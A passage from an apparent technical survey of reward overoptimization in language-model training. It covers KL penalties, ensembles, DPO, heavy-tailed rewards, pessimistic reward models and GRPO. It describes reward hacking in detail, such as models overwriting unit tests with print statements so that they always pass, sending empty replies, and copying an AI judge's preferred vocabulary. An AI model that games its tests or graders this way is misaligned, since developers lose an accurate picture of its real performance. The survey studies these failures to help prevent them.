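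PPO applied more pressure, and without a KL penalty the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. With these rules, adding a penalty of β = 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of performance, and longer runs of 10,000 steps stayed stable. With a single reward model, stopping overoptimization required β = 0.2, which significantly lowered the true reward.

The KL penalty is twenty times weaker at β = 0.01 than at β = 0.2. For an exploit with a base probability of one in a million, this lowers the break-even gain from 2.76 to 0.14. A penalty that weak would not prevent most exploits of a single reward model, so the ensemble must have removed much of their gain. The lower β also greatly reduced the penalty on good answers, which probably explains why performance held up.

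Ensembles fail when all their members make the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues studied how common this is by pretraining five language models at each of three sizes, differing only in their random seeds, and turning each into five reward models. All 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But two reward models from different pretraining runs ranked different answers first out of 16 more than half the time, both for summaries and for assistant replies. Reward models from the same pretraining run were more alike, and each overrated the answers that the others scored highest.

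Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles whose members shared one, and both beat a single reward model. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking, which persisted where the members of an ensemble shared a bias. Summarizers trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for overall quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats.

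Coste and colleagues' ensembles shared a single pretraining run, which is the weaker arrangement, yet their results look better. This may be partly because they measured success with a gold reward model, which cannot reveal a bias it shares with its proxies. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, so both studies probably understate overoptimization in real RLHF.

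### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Some methods skip the reward model altogether. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty in reverse. Rearranged, the formula gives

r(y) = β·ln[ π(y)/π₀(y) ] + constant

so every policy implies a reward. DPO adjusts the policy until the implied reward of the preferred answer in each comparison exceeds that of the rejected one. There is no separate network to exploit, so it might seem that overoptimization should disappear.

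In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β, which sets the strength of the KL penalty, and had GPT-4 compare the results with human-written summaries. As the KL divergence increased, win rates rose and then fell. In the runs with the weakest penalties, performance peaked after the model had seen only a quarter of the training data.

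Gao and colleagues' RL curve fitted these win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n curve. The data are not enough to distinguish the two forms.

The cause seems to be that the comparisons leave much of the policy undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, where the data contain two comparisons of the first and second answers, with opposite results. The training objective then requires only that the policy treat those two answers alike. A policy that splits its output between them satisfies this, but so does one that always gives the third answer, which nobody has evaluated. Ordinary RLHF applies the penalty to whatever the policy writes, whereas in DPO β enters only through the answers in the dataset, so the policy can shift toward other answers without being penalized.

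Model size affected overoptimization here, in contrast to Gao and colleagues' result. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL divergences than the larger models at the same β and began to overoptimize almost immediately. With IPO, the 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no overoptimization. The findings are compatible because in DPO a larger policy is also a larger implied reward model, and Gao and colleagues found larger reward models harder to exploit.

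Smaller models also relied more on crude cues such as length. But correcting for length did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

### The same divergence can do different damage

A KL divergence of 10 nats can reflect different amounts of optimization, depending on the method. Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the true reward and to overoptimize. Part of a trained policy's divergence may come from changes that affect neither the proxy reward nor the true reward. When they plotted gold scores (their measure of true reward) against proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, although PPO reached a higher peak gold score.

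Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares three ways of applying pressure: training a model's weights, selecting among its answers, and rewriting its prompt. The paper is theoretical, with a small numerical example and no new experiments on language models. It starts with a general limit on what a KL divergence can do. Define the gap as a policy's average proxy reward minus its average true reward. If the proxy's errors lie in a range of width M, then moving the policy changes the gap by at most

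M·√(KL/2)

Suppose that both rewards lie between 0 and 1, so M is at most 2. At 0.02 nats, the gap can grow by no more than 0.2. At 2 nats, the limit is 2, which is the most the gap could grow anyway. Choosing the best of 19 answers reaches 2 nats, and Coste and colleagues' PPO runs reached 150 and sometimes more. The guarantee applies to any kind of optimization, but it is only informative at KL divergences much smaller than those most RLHF runs reach.

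A policy can also move further from the base policy than another and exploit the proxy less. In one of Wahi's examples, the base policy gives three answers equally often, and the proxy wrongly awards a point to the second. A policy that gives the first answer 70% of the time and the others 15% each is 0.28 nats from the base policy, and its gap is only 0.15. A policy that gives the second answer 40% of the time is 0.013 nats away, but its gap is 0.4.

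Wahi's main example has five possible outputs, and Wahi calculates every result exactly. The proxy overrates two outputs that are both poor and rare. As the KL coefficient β fell to 0.05, the true reward rose from 0.31 to 0.67 and then dropped to 0.40. With best-of-n, the true reward reached 0.68 and then fell toward 0.10 as n grew.

Wahi then moved the proxy's largest error to a bad output that the base policy already produced half the time, and both methods lowered the true reward from the start. This agrees with the break-even formula, in which an exploit with a base probability of one half has a break-even gain of zero, so no value of β makes it too costly.

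Developers tend to limit the length of a prompt edit rather than its effect on behaviour. A short edit can change the model's output a great deal, so this limit is not equivalent to a KL penalty, though it may resemble one. Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt copied the vocabulary that an AI judge rewarded. The share of answers whose reasoning the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

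### Restarting the penalty from the latest policy

Reference resets periodically make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty. They directly test whether the best policy under a penalty predicts well what training produces. If every round reached its optimum, k rounds with penalty coefficient β would have the same effect as one round with coefficient β/k.

Ackermann and colleagues tested this on Reddit summaries, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model at β = 0.3, with a reset every 200 steps, and compared it with an ordinary run at β = 0.06. After 1,200 steps, the proxy rewards were similar, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. The formula roughly predicts the similar proxy rewards, since six rounds at 0.3 correspond to a β of 0.05, close to 0.06.

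Both runs used the same proxy reward and the same starting policy. If each had reached its optimum, they would have ended with almost the same policy and true reward. At least one must have stopped short of its optimum, and where it stopped affected the true reward much more than the proxy reward.

The advantage appeared in three of the four models that Ackermann and colleagues tried. The table gives the share of summaries that the gold model rated above the reference summary.

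| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Tuning β did not close the gap for the smaller Pythia model. Ackermann and colleagues also kept the original reference and lowered β in steps to match what the resets should achieve in each round. The stepped schedule worked better than a constant β but not as well as resets.

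They attribute the advantage to flatter regions, where the reward model is more accurate and the score is less sensitive to small changes in the policy. The policy reaches such a region late in each round, if training continues after the proxy reward has levelled off. The next round starts there, and the penalty keeps the policy nearby. Lowering β while keeping the original reference does not have this effect. Resets therefore take a lot of compute, because the useful part of each round comes after the reward has stopped improving.

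The benefit of resets may depend on the task. In the instruction-following experiments, resets gave win rates of 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2%, compared with 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% for an ordinary KL penalty. The explanation also has gaps, because the supporting proof assumes continuous actions, whereas language models choose among discrete tokens, and because a region can be flat even though the reward model is wrong throughout it.

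Resets leave the reward model unchanged. Gao and colleagues used their RL curve to estimate what would happen if developers also collected fresh comparisons and trained a new reward model in each round. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, k rounds that cover a total distance d give

R = d(a − b·ln d + b·ln k)

The peak is then k times as high and k times as far away in d. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction and expected it to fail once the rounds became too short.

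## Reward errors that a KL penalty barely charges for

The KL penalty for an exploit grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. This is enough to deter exploits if very rare answers score only a little higher than common ones. If scores rise quickly as answers get rarer, the gain in reward eventually exceeds the penalty at every value of β. Which case applies depends on the tail of the reward distribution, or how fast the probability of a score above t falls as t increases.

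### Light and heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability eventually falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at), and light-tailed otherwise. The normal distribution is light-tailed. Fewer than 1% of the values that are at least four standard deviations above its mean reach five. A distribution whose tail falls as a power of t, such as 1/t², is heavy-tailed.

If we count any answer that scores above t as the exploit, its gain is roughly t and its KL penalty is roughly β ln(1/p), where p is the chance that an answer from the base policy scores above t.

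| Base probability p | Cost | When the gain of t exceeds the cost |
|---|---|---|
| About e^(−t²/2) (normal) | βt²/2 | Only for t below about 2/β |
| e^(−t) (exponential) | βt | Only if β is below 1 |
| 1/t² (power law) | 2β ln t | For every large enough t, whatever β is |

### High reward at almost no KL divergence

Kwa and colleagues proved the stronger result that if proxy rewards are heavy-tailed under the base policy, then for any target average proxy reward and any positive limit on the KL divergence, some policy exceeds the target and stays within the limit. They construct such a policy by raising the probability of scoring above a threshold t to c/t, for some constant c, while keeping the base policy's relative probabilities on each side of the threshold.

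Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t² for t of at least 1. The average score is then 2, and answers scoring above t average 2t. Now raise the chance of exceeding t to 10/t.

| Threshold t | Chance before | Chance after | Rise in average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 20 | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 0.0013 |
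| 10 million | 1 in 100 trillion | 1 in a million | 20 | 0.000017 |

The divergence is approximately

KL ≈ (10/t) · (ln(10t) − 1)

The log-ratio for each use of the exploit grows only logarithmically with t, from 9.2 nats in the first row to 13.8 in the second. Each use yields a hundred times as much reward, so the exploit has to be used only a hundredth as often. The total KL divergence therefore shrinks toward zero as t rises. For comparison, raising the average of a normally distributed reward by 20 standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least 200 nats.

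The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty does not apply here. Its normalizing constant Z is infinite, so for every policy there is a better one.

If the true reward is light-tailed and only the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy's proxy reward can grow without limit while its KL divergence from the base policy goes to zero, and its true reward ends up no higher than the base policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". The name is a little misleading, because the optimization achieves nothing rather than doing harm.

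They also proved that lowering β toward zero raises the true reward without limit if the proxy is the true reward plus an independent error, both parts are light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit. When both parts are standard normal, the best policy raises each by 1/β. Half of the proxy's increase is error, but the true reward still rises by 20 at β = 0.05 and by 40 at β = 0.025.

The same division appears when a developer selects answers with high proxy scores. Kwa and Thomas explain why in an earlier forum post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*. The proxy score is the sum of the true reward and an error. If both are normally distributed, a very high score most likely combines a fairly high true reward with a fairly high error. With heavy tails, one of the two usually accounts for almost all of the score. If the error has the heavier tail, selecting only the highest scores yields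 answers with enormous errors and ordinary quality.

### Tests of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models that had done reasonably well on a standard benchmark. One was based on Pythia 1.4B and the other was Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model. They also had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 short texts and scored those with Starling.

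Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's text looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to classify, with a somewhat heavier tail than a normal distribution and one outlier. The result for Llama's text matters more because Llama is a far more realistic base policy than a random token generator.

These samples are weak evidence about very rare answers, because a distribution could look normal in 30,000 samples and still have a heavy tail that begins at one answer in a million. The search for high-scoring strings reached much further into the tail and found only a modest gain at an enormous KL divergence, but it was far from exhaustive. The theorem about true reward also concerns the errors, which nobody observed directly, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

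*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) similarly reports that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. To study the heavy-tailed case, its experiments add heavy-tailed disturbances to the training signal. It suggests that such rewards could arise naturally from unfamiliar inputs, poor calibration or occasional outliers.

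### How far the theorems apply

A bounded reward rules out unlimited gains at a small KL divergence. If every answer scores between 0 and 1, a policy 0.0013 nats from the reference policy can raise its average score by at most about 0.025. Strictly speaking, every reward model is bounded, because a language model with a finite context window can write only finitely many texts. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over that range.

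Clipping the reward can introduce a new flaw. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a trading agent with clipped rewards would ignore how far its largest gains and losses exceed the limit. The limit also has to apply to each answer. If the developer caps only the average reward, the policy can get close to the cap with a few extreme exploits and then improve its objective by reducing its KL divergence, which moves the true reward back toward the base policy's level.

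The assumption that errors are independent of true reward is doubtful too. The theorem about high reward at almost no KL divergence holds without this assumption, but the reassuring theorem and the results on selecting high-scoring answers depend on it. Kwa and colleagues think that Gao and colleagues' runs overoptimized because the errors depended on the true reward, but they acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

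Their counterexample needs only a little dependence between the errors and the true reward. Let the true reward be standard normal. The proxy is exact for very good and very bad answers, but for answers within one standard deviation of average it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality and have light tails. Yet nearly all the answers that pass a very high threshold are middling ones with large positive noise. Kwa and colleagues say that the average true reward of the selected answers goes to 0 as the threshold rises. It should approach 1, because selection still favours the best of the middling answers, but in either case it stops growing.

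The theorem on heavy tails shows that useless policies with small KL penalties exist, but not that training finds them. For example, an answer with a base probability of 1 in 10 billion has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing in a run that samples 100,000 answers. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, the reward and the KL divergence would more likely both grow, which might let the true reward grow too.

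They are more concerned about developers who adjust β to hold the KL divergence at a fixed value. To raise its proxy reward further, the policy must then make its exploits more extreme and offset the added divergence by exploiting less often or giving up improvements in quality. They argue that the policy loses less by giving up quality once the proxy reward is already large. They base this argument on a toy model and did not test it in training.

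### When the base policy is only an imitation

A KL penalty also relies on the base policy to give unwanted behaviour a low probability. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that a base policy trained to imitate people may fail to do so in unfamiliar situations. The penalty measures distance from the imitator rather than from the people it imitates. If the imitator very occasionally takes an action that people never take, a policy identical to the imitator has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the people.

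The theorem concerns an ideal imitator, which considers every computer program that could have produced the human behaviour so far. It gives each program a prior weight of 2^(−length), with length in bits, and updates the weights as it sees more behaviour. For any program that predicts people well, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until an unprecedented event occurs, then pursues as much reward as possible. Both programs fit the past data equally well, so the longer one keeps its share of the weight.

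If the extra instructions take b bits, the imitator gives the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of roughly 2^(−b) or more. Adopting that behaviour then adds at most about 0.69b nats of KL divergence from the imitator. For 100 extra bits, that is at most about 69 nats over the policy's whole lifetime. Some of Coste and colleagues' PPO runs reached more than twice that divergence. Near-optimal behaviour can stay this close to the imitator because "find whatever maximizes this reward" is a short instruction, even when carrying it out is complicated.

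More training data helps very little. It leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, but Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

No one can build the ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues ran an experiment with Mixtral 8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. A policy played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. The policy's reward was how positive a separate sentiment model rated the student's replies. The researchers had trouble tuning an ordinary KL penalty because the policy either learned nothing or found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty. They instead gave the policy a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

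With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then did the same, and the sentiment model scored each empty reply as neutral, at 0.5. The first few silences used most of the 20 nats, and after them Mixtral, the base model, assigned high probability to further silence. In terms of the break-even condition, using the exploit had raised its base probability. With 10 nats, the policy managed to stay silent only some of the time. GPT-3.5 rated the base policy's conversations better than the 20-nat policy's 88.7% of the time, and better than the 10-nat policy's 84.7% of the time.

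A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly answers a student with silence in even that small a share of real conversations. When they made the conversations longer without raising the KL budget, empty replies were at least as frequent, so a small KL divergence per token doesn't rule out this behaviour. The experiment supports the claim that simple behaviour incurs only a small KL penalty. It doesn't show that the behaviour was simple because it maximized reward, and an awkward silence is very different from the loss of control that the theorem is meant to address.

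They propose replacing p with a "pessimistic" imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the people it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person for help. If the set contains an accurate model, an action that people would never take has a probability of zero, so the KL penalty for taking it is infinite and outweighs any finite gain in reward. Cohen and colleagues do not know how to compute such an imitator for a large language model, and they are reluctant to substitute an ensemble where mistakes could be catastrophic.

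### Chi-squared penalties

Another option is to keep the same base policy and charge more for rarity. The chi-squared divergence is

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y)² / π₀(y) − 1

KL divergence charges an answer according to the logarithm of how much more common it has become, whereas χ² charges according to the ratio itself. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use a penalty of β/2 per unit of χ². For a single exploit with reward gain Δ, the best share under that penalty is

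s = p + p(1−p)Δ/β

as long as this is no more than 1. The gain at which the exploit makes up half the output changes from about β ln(1/p) to about β/(2p).

| | KL penalty | χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even gain for a rare exploit | β ln(1/p) | β/(2p) |
| Greatest increase in its probability | e^(Δ/β) times | 1 + Δ/β times |
| Share if p is one in a million, Δ = 1, β = 0.1 | 2.2% | 0.0011% |
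| The same with β = 0.05 | 99.8% | 0.0021% |

Rarity now gives strong protection, and halving β no longer lets the exploit take over. But the penalty limits good answers in the same way, so an excellent answer with a base probability of one in a million would also stay near one in 100,000.

The χ² penalty also helps in the heavy-tailed example. The policies in that table all have a χ² divergence of about 100, however high the threshold, so the penalty no longer shrinks toward zero. But a χ² penalty reliably limits the gain only when the reward has finite variance under the base policy. With a tail of 1/t², the variance is just barely infinite, and a policy that spreads its added probability over many thresholds could still get around the penalty.

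Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derived a guarantee from the χ² divergence. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and measure each reward's gain in standard deviations under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

With a correlation of 0.8 and a χ² of 1, a proxy gain of one standard deviation guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the bound falls to −0.25, so improvement is no longer guaranteed. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this framework, also explains that a weaker correlation calls for a stronger penalty. A designer who cannot measure the true reward will usually have to guess the correlation.

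For an agent that acts over many steps, the usual penalty compares its choices with the base policy's in each situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy with a proxy reward for saving money gave slightly less insulin at each step. Its individual choices stayed close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalized differences in the policies' occupancy measures, which record how often each situation or action occurs over time. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two comparisons are equivalent.

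The table gives the median true reward over five runs in four of their environments, with each method at its best penalty strength. Higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL, choices | χ², choices | KL, occupancy | χ², occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
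| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |

Most of the improvement in the glucose and pandemic simulations came from comparing occupancy, not from replacing KL with χ². In RLHF, the advantage of χ² was smaller than the variation between KL runs. Laidlaw and colleagues also used the true reward to pick the best penalty strength, which a real developer could not do. The χ² penalty tended to work over a wider range of strengths, which matters more in practice.

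Huang and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO to apply a mix of χ² and KL penalties. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4o compare its summaries with a baseline. At β = 0.05, the two methods did about the same after one pass over the data, with χPO beating the baseline 56.5% of the time and DPO 55.8%. After four passes, the figures were 48.0% and 38.0%. At β = 0.005, χPO won 50.6% of the time after one pass and 51.6% after four, while DPO fell from 14.7% to 0.5%. The KL penalty alone did about as well as the mix when it was well tuned, but far worse when it was badly tuned.

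Developers have mostly kept the KL penalty anyway. Lambert writes that many alternatives have been used in one version of a model and dropped from the next.

### Pessimistic reward models

Pessimistic reward models reduce the reward gain Δ without changing the KL penalty. They do this by giving lower scores to answers whose quality is uncertain from the training comparisons.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, did this by training a reward model against its own highest-scoring answers. At each step, they sampled 64 answers to a prompt from a base policy and selected the one the reward model scored highest. They then adjusted the reward model to lower that answer's score relative to a reference policy's answer, while still requiring it to predict the human comparisons. An exploit therefore loses its high score unless the comparisons support it.

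They then trained 1-billion-parameter summarizers with PPO and had a larger language model compare the summaries with human-written ones.

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without | KL divergence without (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, the pessimistic reward prevented the collapse seen with the ordinary reward, even though the policy moved 114 nats from its starting point. Adding a KL penalty to the pessimistic reward made the results worse, probably because it also discouraged good answers that already scored well under that reward. But the best pessimistic run beat the ordinary reward with a KL penalty by only 0.6 percentage points. Xu and colleagues also tested their method on continuing film reviews in a positive tone, a task where they knew the true reward exactly. It scored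 98.3, against 91.8 for PPO with an ordinary reward and a KL penalty. Both tests used small models and a fixed set of comparisons.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, calculate how pessimistic the reward should be. They treat each answer's reward as uncertain, with mean μ and variance σ², and imagine an adversary who can make the reward worse but pays a KL cost of β for doing so. If the uncertainty is normally distributed, the reward to use in training is

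μ − σ²/(2β)

Coste and colleagues tested three ways of combining an ensemble, and all three are versions of this idea. A very large β gives the mean, a very small β gives the lowest score, and the normal approximation gives the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

If the reward model is certain about ordinary answers but not about the exploit, the margin becomes

m = β ln[ (1−p)/p ] − Δ + σ²/(2β)

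As β falls, the KL term shrinks but the discount for uncertainty grows. Take an exploit with a base probability of one in a million and a gain of 1. At β = 0.05, it would make up 99.8% of the output without the discount. If the standard deviation of its score is 0.3, the discount is 0.9, and the exploit's share drops to about seven in a million. Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the adversary and the policy only for simplicity, and a developer could set the two separately.

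The discount is only as good as the estimate of uncertainty. With five reward models, the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71%. Heavy-tailed uncertainty makes the exact calculation unstable, so Hahami and colleagues suggest using a low quantile of the possible scores instead. Averaging several independent evaluations, as a reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* proposed, does not remove heavy tails. If each of five independent errors exceeds a high threshold t with a probability of about 1/t², their average exceeds it with a probability of about 1/(5t²), which is five times smaller but shrinks no faster as t grows. A mistake that every reward model in an ensemble shares produces no disagreement, so it is not discounted.

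## Tasks graded by tests, where honest success is scarce

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model using a program that marks each answer as pass or fail. Because every answer gets one of these two results, the program can't overrate an answer by a very large amount, as a learned reward model can.

Many RLVR runs use an algorithm called GRPO. For each problem, the model generates a group of answers, often 8 or 16. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training reinforces or suppresses that answer. If all the answers pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

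Checkers also make mistakes, and *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of them. Rule-based mathematics checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, and at least 99% of the answers they accept are right. Unit tests more often accept wrong answers. In one audit of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, an automated attacker found incorrect patches that passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks.

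### Why developers dropped the KL penalty

In *DAPO* (2025), a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University trained a 32-billion-parameter model to score 50% on a hard mathematics competition, up from almost zero. They left out the KL penalty because a model that learns to write long chains of reasoning can move far from the base policy anyway. Liu, Chen and colleagues gave another reason in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). A rule-based checker, unlike a reward model, has no training data for the policy to stray from. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation of running a second copy of the model.

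*Magistral* (2025) and *UloRL* (2025) followed DAPO in dropping the penalty. *Magistral* reports that GRPO policies diverged substantially even with it. *Learning When to Think* (2026) also sets β to zero, so that the model can learn behaviour that the base policy rarely shows, such as stopping its reasoning early.

Of these arguments, only Liu and colleagues' directly concerns exploits, and it is half right. A checker's accuracy does not depend on how familiar an answer looks, but the checker can have a flaw that the base policy rarely triggers. Without a penalty, the objective does not discourage the policy from moving toward that flaw. Ackermann and colleagues warn that dropping the penalty is even riskier when a reward model or an AI judge does the scoring.

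Some developers kept the penalty to stabilize training. *Ring-Zero* (2026) used one for a trillion-parameter model. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed without a penalty when rewards were sparse, but that penalty measured distance from the policy that had just produced the samples rather than from a fixed starting point.

*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that a penalty coefficient β of only 0.0001 could prevent collapse. A penalty that small does little to deter exploits, and the model still gamed its reward. It left the reasoning section empty in some answers, and when the researchers added a reward for length, it padded some answers with extra formatting tags.

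### What still holds an exploit back

Even at β = 0, GRPO uses clipping to limit how much one batch of answers can change the policy. With the usual setting, training stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by 20%, so a token at 1% can reach about 1.2%. DAPO raised the limit to 28% because the lower one held back rare but useful tokens. The limit is relative to the policy that generated the batch, so it starts afresh with each new batch. At 28% per batch, a token could go from one in a million to near certainty in about 56 batches. Clipping therefore slows the learning of an exploit but doesn't remove the reward for it.

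The policy also has to produce the exploit before training can reinforce it, but large runs draw many samples. DAPO sampled 16 answers to each of 512 problems at every step, for a total of 8,192 answers. At that rate, an exploit with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each sample would appear about once every 122 steps.

The most important remaining protection is competition from honest answers. Suppose an exploit passes in a group of 16 answers. Its advantage is 0 if the other 15 also pass, 1 if seven of them pass, and 3.9 if none do. The last figure is so high partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a step Liu and colleagues removed from their version because it gives too much weight to very easy and very hard problems. Without the division, the three advantages are 0, 0.5 and 0.94.

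DAPO also discards problems on which every answer passes or every answer fails. This normally removes problems that are far too hard for the model. But if only one answer passes, by a lucky guess or a trick, the problem stays in the batch and training reinforces only that answer.

### When cheating and honest work earn the same score

Under a KL penalty with weight β, the best policy keeps the ratio between the probabilities of two equally rewarded answers the same as in the base policy. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) uses this known result as its baseline, in which exploits make up the same share of each problem's accepted answers as they do under the base policy, whatever β is. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), as β shrinks, the best policy approaches the base policy with all rejected answers removed.

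Suppose that the base policy cheats successfully once in 1,000 tries, and that passing earns 1 and failing earns 0.

| Honest success under the base policy | Exploits among accepted answers | Exploits among all answers, β = 0.2 | Exploits among all answers, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.1% | 5.7% | 9.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90.9% | 12.8% | 87.3% |
| Never | 100% | 12.9% | 95.7% |

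The checker's flaw and the base policy's rate of cheating are the same in every row, and only the difficulty of the problem changes. The exploit earns almost no more reward than the best available alternative when the model can often solve the problem, but it gains the full point when the model never solves it, because the alternative is failure. Lowering β makes more answers pass without changing the share of accepted answers that cheat.

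An average over many problems can hide this. Suppose the model solves half the problems once in 10 tries and the other half once in 10,000, and cheats once in 1,000 tries on every problem. Under the base policy, exploits make up 2% of all accepted answers, because nearly all accepted answers come from the easier problems. Once training has made almost every answer pass, exploits make up 46%, although their share on each problem has not changed. Li and colleagues calculated a smaller rise of this kind, 5.7 percentage points.

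Actual training does not preserve the ratio exactly. Take one exploit and one honest solution to the same problem, and a simple policy with a separate parameter for each answer. Without a KL penalty, the log-odds of the exploit against the honest solution change at a rate proportional to

(1 − pass rate) × (probability of exploit − probability of honest solution)

Training favors whichever is more common, honest solutions or exploits, and the gap between them widens fastest while most answers still fail. If the model solves a problem honestly once in 100 tries and cheats once in 1,000, training pushes the exploit's share of passing answers below 9%. If the model cheats at the same rate but solves the problem honestly only once in 10,000 tries, training pushes that share above 91%.

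An exploit also has to work reliably. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which Egashira and colleagues made an arithmetic checker accept wrong answers that contained a chosen trigger. When the trigger was the word "python", true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the trigger was starting the answer with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because honest answers earned more reward.

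### The rebound experiment

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tracked the competition between cheating and honest work step by step. They trained Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion) on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing all the tests. The models could also overwrite the function that ran the tests, although no prompt told them to. Each run lasted 200 steps, with 256 answers per step and a β of 0.001, too low to deter an exploit worth 3.

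Training went through three phases:

- **Steps 0 to 10:** Many answers rewrote the tests from the very first step, but most of these attempts failed. The models wrote new tests that their own code could not pass.
- **Steps 10 to 25:** The models largely stopped rewriting the tests and tried to solve the problems, with little success.
- **From step 25:** Cheating returned in a different form. The models replaced the tests with print statements, which cannot fail, and this strategy soon dominated.

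Both models followed this pattern with all five random seeds. The retreat makes sense because a rewritten test that still fails earns no more than an honest failure. The print statement eventually became the dominant exploit, and its base probability must have been much lower than the many early attempts at cheating suggest. Wu and Tang think the honest phase may have made the models better at identifying what would pass. They did not test this, and the print statements could have appeared by chance and spread because they always worked.

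After training, Phi cheated in 99.9% of its answers to test problems and Llama in 78.9%. The models had also learned less about programming. Without access to the tests, Phi solved 1.2% of the problems and Llama solved 1.9%, compared with 15.2% and 6.8% for the same models trained without that access.

Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to cheating because honest reward was scarce. To test this, they first switched to easy and medium problems. Phi never returned to cheating, but Llama, which solved fewer of the problems, still did. They then limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, trying caps from 50 down to 10. Lower caps made both models return to cheating sooner.

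The caps are the cleaner test because they leave the problems unchanged, though a model that trains on fewer correct answers probably improves more slowly at honest programming. Either way, honest answers supply less of the reward, and cheating takes over sooner.

### Exploits that work on every problem

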